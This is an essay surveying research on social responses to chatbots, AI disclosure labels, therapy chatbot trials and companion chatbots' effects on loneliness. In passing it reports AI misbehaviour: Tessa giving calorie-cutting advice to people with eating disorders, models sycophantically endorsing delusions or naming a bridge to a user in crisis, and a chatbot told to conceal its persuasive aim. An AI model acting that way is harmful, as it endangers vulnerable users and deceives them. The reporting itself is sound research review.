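Labeling a chatbot as an AI can correct the belief that it is a person, but someone can accept the label and still think that AIs have feelings. Social responses to a chatbot are the hardest to address with a label, because they don't depend on a false belief.

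### The polite students

In the early 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, began testing whether people apply the rules of social life to computers. They took known findings about how people treat each other and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. By the time their book came out, they had 35 studies of how people respond to computers, television and other media.

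Their best-known experiment was about politeness. People are usually kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks for their opinion than when someone else does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, 1999) tested whether this also holds when the teacher is a computer.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates, all used to email and word processing, each took a lesson on a desktop computer. It showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question multiple-choice test. It told every student that 8 answers were right, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated its performance by judging how well 21 descriptions, such as "helpful" and "warm", fitted the session. Ten gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper.

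The researchers had removed almost everything that might make the computer seem human. It had no face or voice, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I". Even so, the students who answered on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered in the other room. The first group's answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

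Other experiments produced similar results. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues used a minimal set of cues to give computers a dominant or submissive manner. They reported that their 48 participants responded to the computers as they would to people with similar manners. Nass and Moon's later review, *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), described people applying gender stereotypes to computers.

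Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, concluded that such responses are automatic, and that people have them "even though they believe it is not reasonable to do so". They thought evolution explained this, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, and people never needed to check. People can override the response, as a frightened viewer does by repeating that it's only a movie, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up when they are tired or busy.

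If this is right, knowing that a chatbot is a machine protects people only weakly, because someone confiding in it late at night is unlikely to keep making that effort. Reeves and Nass thought that people rarely believe a machine is human, so their work lends little support to Weizenbaum's talk of delusion. It fits Scheutz's warning better, although rating a computer one point higher is a much weaker response than loving it.

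### Do people still respond this way?

People may respond socially to a machine without treating it as they would treat a person. For *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students discuss, by typing, which items would be most useful after a plane crash in the desert. All the students received replies from the same script, but the researchers told some that a program was replying and others that it was a student next door.

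People who believed their partner was another student wrote longer comments than those who knew it was a program. They also made more than four times as many remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures or hostile comments (an average of 11.9, against 2.8). Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they took for a human than one they took for a computer. Knowing that the partner was a program seems to remove much, but not all, of people's usual social behaviour.

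A later experiment did not reproduce the politeness result. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper group. (CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory that grew out of Nass's work.) Participants rated the computer 5.7 on average, whether they answered on the same machine or on another one.

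Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty. In the early 1990s few people had used a computer that behaved socially, whereas now people see a desktop computer as ordinary equipment. If so, people may stop responding socially to chatbots within a generation. Some earlier studies fit this explanation. In one that Heyselaar cites, people talked with a chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of intimacy fell with each conversation.

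A few generous students could also have produced the whole original difference, since each group had only ten people. Heyselaar also points out that people now tend to assume all computers are connected, so they may have been polite to both machines. That would explain why both new averages are close to the 5.6 from the original polite group, though this could be a coincidence.

Researchers draw opposite conclusions about newer machines. *One size fits all?* found that people did not show robots the consideration they show other people, and suggests that robots may no longer be novel. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the effect will persist with chatbots, which are still new and give stronger social cues. The point about cues is persuasive because a companion chatbot uses the user's name, writes "I" and expresses emotion, all of which Nass deliberately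 left out. A failed experiment with a desktop computer is therefore weak evidence about chatbots.

Some evidence also suggests that familiarity doesn't weaken the response. *CompanionSim* (2026) had Americans rate simulated chats and found that frequent users of AI rated the chatbots as more humanlike and trusted them considerably more. But people who like chatbots also use them more, so this doesn't show that use increases trust.

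### What labels do

Labelling a conversation partner as an AI makes people feel somewhat less close to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German students swapped answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. Some answers came from real students and others from a language model writing as invented students. The researchers labelled both kinds of partner sometimes as human and sometimes as AI.

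Among the 334 students in this comparison, closeness averaged 4.17 after conversations labelled human and 3.72 after those labelled AI. Students who believed they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer to it by the end than at the start, compared with an increase of about 1.2 points in the other group. This is good evidence that people can begin to bond with something they believe is a machine. It does not show whether they thought the machine had feelings or treated the invented student like a character in a story.

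In politics, AI labels have made little difference to persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave each of 1,601 Americans a message, written by a language model, arguing for a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points out of 100, and the effect did not differ significantly between messages labelled as AI, labelled as human or not labelled. Most participants believed the labels.

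Those participants only read a text. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested live conversation in July 2026, the week before a European rule on disclosure took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support rose by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably made little difference because people already knew they were talking to a machine. At least 98% of each group recognised the chatbot as an AI, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

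Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot colder and the conversation more manipulative. People became more resistant when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do. An order to conceal something is unusually damning, though, and a company's own notice would probably be gentler. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect might fade as people get used to such notices.

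Doubts about a chatbot's neutrality can have a similar effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers gave some people reason to suspect a chatbot of political bias. Those people found it less persuasive and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again.

Two experiments on correcting false beliefs had different results on whether an AI label matters. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued with 955 people about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs, and it was equally effective whether the researchers called it an AI or an expert. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), confidence in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by about 13 points when people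 thought they were debating a human and by 7 when they knew they were debating an AI.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sources when their health is at stake and may have become warier of chatbots. The two studies also used different methods. Boissin and colleagues used the word "expert" without specifying a human, and about a fifth of the people who heard it suspected an AI. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This may have left a more trusting group, although those excluded had held their beliefs about as strongly as the rest.

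In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was arguing against false beliefs, so the label made people more resistant to a correction. Resistance to persuasion helps people only when what they hear is misleading.

### Could reminders hurt?

Some states, including New York and California, now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo give two main arguments that these reminders could backfire with people who seek out a chatbot for company. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

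Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine may increase their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. WUWM (2026) reports a related worry, that users may reveal intimate things that would be legally protected if they told a doctor or lawyer. But Kleinert and colleagues found that students revealed about as much whether their partner was labelled a human or a machine, so a reminder may not lead people to confide more. Those students, however, had less reason to fear gossip than someone with a painful secret.

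The other argument is that isolated people may find it distressing to be reminded that their main source of support isn't a person. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which analysed posts by users of Character.AI, found that a chatbot's artificial nature could pain them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts, because one young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

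That message shows how dangerous such an attachment can become, but not that a reminder would make it worse. The participant who felt sad about venting evidently already knew it was an AI. An automatic notice in the middle of a painful conversation could plausibly add to the hurt, but showing this would take a trial that compares users who get reminders with users who don't. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. They want research on when to send and pause them and, according to Michigan State University (2026), how best to word them.

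*CompanionSim* hints at the likely benefits of telling people that a chatbot is a machine. When a simulated chatbot said it was not human, raters liked it less and had less confidence in its judgement. Their emotional trust in it, which is closer to attachment, did not fall.

### What would settle the dispute

The table sorts the main experiments by what differed between their groups and what the researchers measured.

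| Study | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Nass; Heyselaar | Which computer asked the questions | Social response (politeness) |
| Shechtman and Horowitz | Belief that the partner was human | Social response (remarks about the relationship) |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Belief that the partner was human | Social response (closeness) |
| Gallegos and colleagues; Boissin and colleagues; Ballot and colleagues | Belief about who wrote the arguments | Persuasion |
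| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | An AI label, with or without the chatbot's purpose | Persuasion and warmth towards the chatbot |
| *CompanionSim* | What the chatbot wrote, including disclaimers | Liking, trust and how human it seemed |

None of these experiments tried to change whether people believed the machine had feelings, the belief that most troubled Sparrow and Turkle. People may also keep this belief when a label tells them they are talking to a machine. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most Replika users reported a connection at least as strong as those they had with people, while remaining unsure what Replika was.

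A decisive experiment would spend several months following people who already use a companion chatbot. Researchers would first ask what they believed about it, then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get ordinary reminders that the chatbot is an AI. Another would get an explanation that it doesn't miss them when they leave, and of how the company profits when they stay. A third would get no notices, but their chatbot would be redesigned so that it never claims to have feelings. The fourth would carry on as before. Closeness isn't a harm in itself, so the researchers would measure not only how close people felt to the chatbot, but also whether they bought what it recommended and whether they could cut down when they wanted to.

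*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either using Replika or doing an activity without AI, and tested whether those who saw the chatbot as more human were more affected by it.

If the redesign made users harder to exploit but understanding the explanation did not, the critics would be right that the machines themselves must change. If the explanation worked as well as the redesign, a good notice would be enough. The result would most likely fall somewhere in between, because even the full disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment left about half of the chatbot's influence in place.

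## Can a program safely give therapy?

McCarthy wanted to judge machine therapy by its results, and Colby recommended it to hospitals only if it worked. Researchers have now run dozens of trials. Chatbots designed for therapy seem to reduce depression slightly over a few weeks or months, at least in people who are not severely ill. Their safety is harder to judge, partly because clinicians or trained staff monitored the conversations in the most encouraging trials, a safeguard that people who confide in ChatGPT don't have.

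### Programs before language models

Some of the early scripted programs did well. In a trial published in 1990, Selmi and colleagues compared MORTON, their computer course of cognitive behaviour therapy, with a human therapist who followed a similar plan and with patients who got treatment only if they asked for it. The computer and the therapist did about equally well, both did better than treatment on request, and the benefit was still there two months later. But with only 36 patients, the trial could easily have missed a difference between the computer and the therapist.

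Isaac Marks's treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder became BT Steps, a program that patients worked through on a telephone keypad. It helped them plan exercises such as touching something they feared was dirty and then not washing for hours. Greist, Marks and colleagues (2002) tested it with 218 patients. On a 40-point scale, symptom scores fell by 5.6 points with the program, 8.0 with a therapist and 1.7 with relaxation exercises. The program was worse than a therapist but much better than relaxation, which is enough to support Colby's argument that programs could help where therapists are scarce.

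The evidence for Colby's own program, Overcoming Depression, was weaker. It was designed to do more than MORTON, combining lessons with typed conversation. In a small trial by Wayne Bowers and colleagues (1993), depressed hospital patients who used it improved less than those who saw a therapist.

Companies sold therapy software to anyone with a home computer. In *The Personal Computer as Therapist*, Tangorra describes one psychiatrist's forty or so programs, on problems from impotence to jealousy, and another's attempt to hypnotise users with on-screen messages. The president of a company that sold a version of ELIZA warned that it was entertainment and that nobody should take it seriously.

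Selmi and colleagues explained that scripted programs stayed marginal partly because they took years to write and many professionals resisted them. Their multiple-choice lessons could also feel like a correspondence course, and many patients gave up. When Simon Gilbody and colleagues (2015) offered two computer courses to British patients with depression, fewer than one in five finished either course. After four months, patients offered the courses were no better off than those who received only usual care from their family doctor.

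### Woebot and Therabot

Chatbots could make the lessons feel more like a conversation. Woebot taught cognitive behaviour therapy through short daily chats, and people had written most of its replies in advance. Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile (2017) had 70 people aged 18 to 28 either use Woebot for two weeks or read an e-book about depression. Depression fell only in the Woebot group, while anxiety fell in both groups.

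Darcy had founded the company behind Woebot, and the trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues followed participants for only two weeks. Its result also stands out from later ones. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 review of 11 trials, found that leaving it out cut a standard measure of disagreement between trials from 87% to 60%. Woebot's app closed in 2025, and Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from US regulators.

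Therabot, from Dartmouth College, composes its own replies using a language model that its developers trained further on therapy dialogues curated by experts. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues reported the first randomised trial of such a program in 2025, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Through online advertisements, they recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot on their phones, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more. The rest went on a waiting list.

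The university's headline figure is a 51% average fall in depressive symptoms, but people on the waiting list improved too. *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service, reports that depression scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 after eight. The difference of about 3.5 points is a worthwhile benefit, and anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. But a treatment can easily outperform a waiting list, because people who get a new treatment expect to feel better. About a quarter of the participants were also having other treatment.

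Staff read every reply, but only after Therabot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Participants sent about 260 messages each, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. That is a low rate, but at 28 interventions for every 106 people, a million users would need more than 260,000, and somebody would have to read the conversations to know when to step in. Colby's estimate of several hundred patients an hour didn't include this work.

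Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, with several more trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Therabot's developers warn that such programs can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

### Larger and longer trials

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested a chatbot named Kai in a trial of 977 distressed university students in Israel (*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, 2026). (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* appears to report the same trial, but with 995 participants.) For 12 weeks, each student used Kai, attended weekly group therapy or stayed on a waiting list. Kai chats through WhatsApp or iMessage and leads people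 through exercises. Its software flagged signs of acute distress to licensed clinicians, who could contact the student. The trial excluded anyone with psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts, and anyone already in treatment.

After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored about two points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than either of the other groups. The Kai group's average had fallen by less than one point, from 7.2 to 6.3. The rest of the gap arose because the other students' anxiety increased, from about 7.5 to 8.7, so Kai may have done more to keep students from getting worse than to make them well. Three months later, most of the advantage remained among the 64% of students who still answered. Kai was not clearly better than group therapy for depression, and it made no difference to symptoms of trauma.

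Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani points out that the trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel and advises against describing the result as AI being "better than therapy". The group therapy was a weak comparison because its sessions had about 20 students each and left them as anxious as those on the waiting list. The report calls the trial preregistered, but it was registered a month after data collection began.

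Two other trials found no benefit. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, researchers gave the chatbot Wysa to London patients who were waiting for therapy, the kind of use the defenders propose. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by about 2.6 points with or without it. But only 76 patients took part and 30 dropped out, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

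*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a year-long trial with 400 Americans from ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a young baby. They got either a maternal-health chatbot or a monthly children's book, and the chatbot had no effect on anxiety or depression. The trial is weak evidence about treatment, because the chatbot wasn't a therapy program and people didn't have to be distressed to take part. But it counts against the idea that simply having a chatbot to consult will improve people's mental health.

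Several reviews have pooled the trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one that covers only generative programs. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a broader one by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews chatbots that deliver cognitive behaviour therapy. The table gives the improvement in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

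| Review | Trials | Improvement in depression | Improvement in anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative programs (in Yesil) | 20 | 0.21 | 0.14, could be zero |
| Chatbots in general (Sohn and colleagues) | 39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Cognitive behaviour therapy (Yuan and colleagues) | 10 | 0.40 | No clear effect |
| Chatbots for depression (*Therapeutic Interaction Features*) | 11 | 0.46, could be zero | Not covered |

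All four estimates for depression are in the same direction, but they are less certain than they appear. Under a stricter calculation, even the 0.21 for generative programs was indistinguishable from zero. Fourteen of the 20 trials in that review had a high risk of bias, as did 35 of Sohn's 39. Participants know whether they have talked to a chatbot, and they usually rate their own symptoms. Few of the trials of generative programs followed people for more than three months.

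The trials of Therabot, Kai and Wysa also took place in fairly rich countries. According to SmarterArticles, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety get any care in low-income countries, whereas the typical wait for talking therapy in England is 21 days. The shortage of therapists is a much stronger argument for using these programs where no therapist is available, but a trial with American volunteers or Israeli students can't show how well a program would work there.

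A program may be most useful when it handles one part of a treatment that already works. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports a study of online cognitive behaviour therapy for social anxiety in which either an AI or a human therapist gave the feedback. Anxiety fell almost as much with the AI as with the human therapist, although participants had expected more from the human.

### The helpline and the chatbot

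The best-known failure involved Tessa, a scripted chatbot that taught people about body image to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) had tested it on 700 women at high risk and found that it reduced their concerns about weight and shape compared with a waiting list.

In spring 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it was closing its telephone and chat helpline, whose few paid staff had just voted to unionise. It planned to keep offering the chatbot Tessa. The association denied that a chatbot was replacing the helpline, but people who came to it for help would have found Tessa and no human to talk to. At the end of May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published the advice she had received from Tessa, which included counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day. That is dangerous advice for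 someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa down within a day or so.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said it had added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions, so the program that gave the advice was not quite the one that Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested. Its use had also changed. They had designed a short prevention course, but a helpline has to deal with people who are already ill. A good trial result applies only to the version and use that were tested.

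### How general chatbots respond in a crisis

In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues tested language models and commercial therapy chatbots with messages that a therapist would need to handle carefully. In one, a user who has just lost a job asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then named a bridge. In another, the user claims to be dead and wonders why everyone is behaving normally, and the chatbots often failed to question the belief. The language models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for a small group of human therapists, and the commercial therapy chatbots did worse than the language models. Moore and colleagues suspected that sycophancy made the models go along with delusions.

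Some later results were better. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions directly, but the chatbots were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, but OpenAI had written and graded the test itself. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that a test of single questions like McBain's can't detect.

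Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date and the weaknesses may have changed. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but was inconsistent at fitting the techniques to the person. How often chatbots harm people in ordinary use remains unknown. SmarterArticles describes an August 2026 review that found 22 types of harm in 119 papers but could not establish how common problems such as sycophancy were.

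### Why a supervised program is a different case

These failures are consistent with the Therabot trial, which doesn't show that ChatGPT is a safe therapist. Researchers running a trial can turn away people with psychosis and arrange for staff to step in when someone is suicidal. Anyone can use a general chatbot, and its maker may not know that a user is ill. The deaths that have led to lawsuits involved general and companion chatbots.

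Therapy programs and general chatbots also have different aims. A course of therapy teaches particular skills and should come to an end. The therapist often has to disagree with the patient, for example when the patient believes that one mistake at work proves they are worthless. Training on human approval can push a general chatbot towards agreeing. A newer general model may still understand a patient better than an older therapy program does, so a specialised label doesn't guarantee quality, as Tessa showed. It matters more whether someone has tested the current version with similar patients and will notice when it goes wrong. Some American states now restrict AI therapy, but it's easier to stop companies from advertising AI therapists than to stop people from telling ChatGPT about their panic attacks.

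### Do patients come to see themselves as objects?

Weizenbaum could accept all the improvements in symptoms and still argue that machine therapy teaches patients to think of themselves as objects. The Therabot and Kai trials measured symptoms, well-being and what people thought of the program, but did not test this claim.

According to Tangorra, the psychologist Ken Kerber asked more than 200 American students in an early survey about different uses of computers. They accepted computers for processing bills but not for making decisions that psychologists usually make, and many feared that computers were dehumanising. Kerber noted that the students seemed to agree with Weizenbaum, but he thought that computer counselling need not be dehumanising and called for more research. The survey covered opinions about machine therapy and did not measure its effects on patients.

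The recent trials offer some indirect evidence that users did not come to feel like objects. Therabot's users rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. In the Kai trial, 92% found the conversations supportive and non-judgemental, and life satisfaction rose slightly. Weizenbaum would have seen the ratings as more proof of the illusion, but the illusion may be part of what helps. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai used it more and improved more, although feeling better could also have made them fonder of it.

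Psychologists already have ways to measure whether people feel less human. Brock Bastian and Nick Haslam (2010), for example, found that people who had been socially excluded rated themselves lower on traits such as warmth and emotional depth. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the same course of therapy from a human, a chatbot or a workbook, and collect such ratings before treatment, afterwards and a year later. They could also ask patients whether they think a machine could understand everything important about a person, since patients might come to believe this without feeling worse about themselves.

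The workbook matters because any standardised course, whoever delivers it, might make people feel like a case to process. If the chatbot's patients alone came to see themselves as more machine-like, Weizenbaum would have been right about the effect, even if their depression had lifted. If they felt as human as the other patients a year later, his claim that machine therapy "necessarily" damages a patient's self-image would be very hard to defend.

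## Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness or cause harm?

A short conversation with a companion chatbot makes many people feel less lonely, about as much as a conversation with a stranger does. Trials that ran for weeks have shown little lasting benefit, and some people come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. Severe harm is rarer and harder to measure. Some users have become deluded or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and families have sued, but nobody knows how many of these people would have been safe without the chatbot.

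### What a short conversation does

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) presents the best evidence for the defenders, from a series of studies. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by about 7 points whether they talked to the AI or to a person, did not clearly change with YouTube, and rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. But after exclusions, only 54 people had talked to the AI and 46 to a person, so the effects of the two could differ by more than these results suggest. The experiment also set a low standard for human company, since the person was a stranger from the same online job site.

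In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness each day. The chatbot users felt about 6 points less lonely after each conversation than before it. Most of the relief had apparently gone by the next day, because before each chat they were on average about as lonely as the other group. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups over the week, so the chatbot probably didn't cause the decline.

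De Freitas and colleagues also compared three programs based on the same language model. A warm companion reduced loneliness by 9 points and a formal assistant by 2. A program that could help only with arithmetic, units and grammar made no difference. People gave the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, and the assistant 25. This supports Weizenbaum's 1966 point about the value of feeling heard.

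### Trials that lasted weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a much longer trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a way to communicate (typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked). On average, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

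The differences between the groups were very small. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavier users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than open-ended ones. The lower dependence is at odds with the idea that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

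News reports gave more attention to another result. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Someone who goes through a break-up in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier in the fourth. Use was also light, averaging about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over ordinary users can therefore hide how chatbots affect this small group.

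Trials with a proper comparison group are less encouraging for the defenders. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-term university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen student, chatted with a caring chatbot named Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but reduced their loneliness no more than the journal.

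Sam expressed more empathy than the students did. The researchers suspect that people also need a chance to care for someone else, which a chatbot can't give them. A simpler explanation may be that a fellow student can become a friend. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many opportunities to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated old people.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games among 183 people. Replika had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. These results don't support the hope that companions will cure loneliness or the view that they are inherently addictive. But people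 assigned to use Replika may be quite different from people who seek it out.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took the chatbots away. They had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Those who stopped for two weeks became very slightly less lonely and met more people face to face. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Their mood and general well-being did not improve.

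This is good evidence of displacement, but not of the kind the critics had in mind. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some wrote that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help, and such small exchanges may do people good. The trial is much weaker evidence about people who rely on a companion chatbot, because it admitted only those who would give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached users would probably have refused.

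### Wanting it more and liking it less

A companion chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term and still create dependence in the long term. Someone may feel better after each evening's conversation but, because they spent those evenings with the chatbot, have fewer people to talk to a year later. They would then need the chatbot more, yet a researcher who measured their loneliness just before and after each conversation would still see an improvement.

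Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for the beginnings of this. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a friendly version were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate friendliness had the strongest effect, and the most effusive version put people off.

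Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in gambling or drug addiction people can want something more as they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues found a mild form of this pattern in 23% of their participants. They estimated that giving people a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations were about emotional subjects. These participants were not addicts, and the researchers had set how often they talked to the chatbot. But the friendly chatbot brought no lasting benefit, since after a month its users did not differ from users of the cold one in emotional health or loneliness.

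| Study | What people did | How long | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatted with a companion once | 15 minutes | Fell by 0.25 standard deviations |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatted with a companion daily | 1 week | Fell by 0.20 with each chat |
| UBC | Chatted with a caring chatbot | 2 weeks | No better than a journal |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Used Replika | 3 weeks | No different from word games |
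| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to a friendly or cold model | 4 weeks | No difference between versions |
| Fang and colleagues | Used ChatGPT in nine different ways | 4 weeks | Unclear, since everyone used a chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI assistants | 2 weeks | Fell by 0.10 compared with giving them up for a day |

Developers usually train chatbots on which reply people prefer in the moment. Kirk and colleagues argue that because friendliness is most appealing then, this method will tend to produce a friendlier chatbot than people would choose after using it for a month.

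### Which came first?

Surveys often find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. Chatbots may make people lonely, lonely people may look for chatbots, or something else, such as illness or a move to a new city, may lead to both. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a single survey. Surveying the same people again later helps, because researchers can see which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a third cause.

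Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more became lonelier later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict any loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the influence runs both ways. That is plausible, but the results depend so much on how loneliness was measured that the study gives little support to either direction. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

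*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Turkle's prediction that undemanding company would crowd out people. The study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still heavily involved with chatbots had lower well-being, and the difference was mostly associated with spending less time with people in person.

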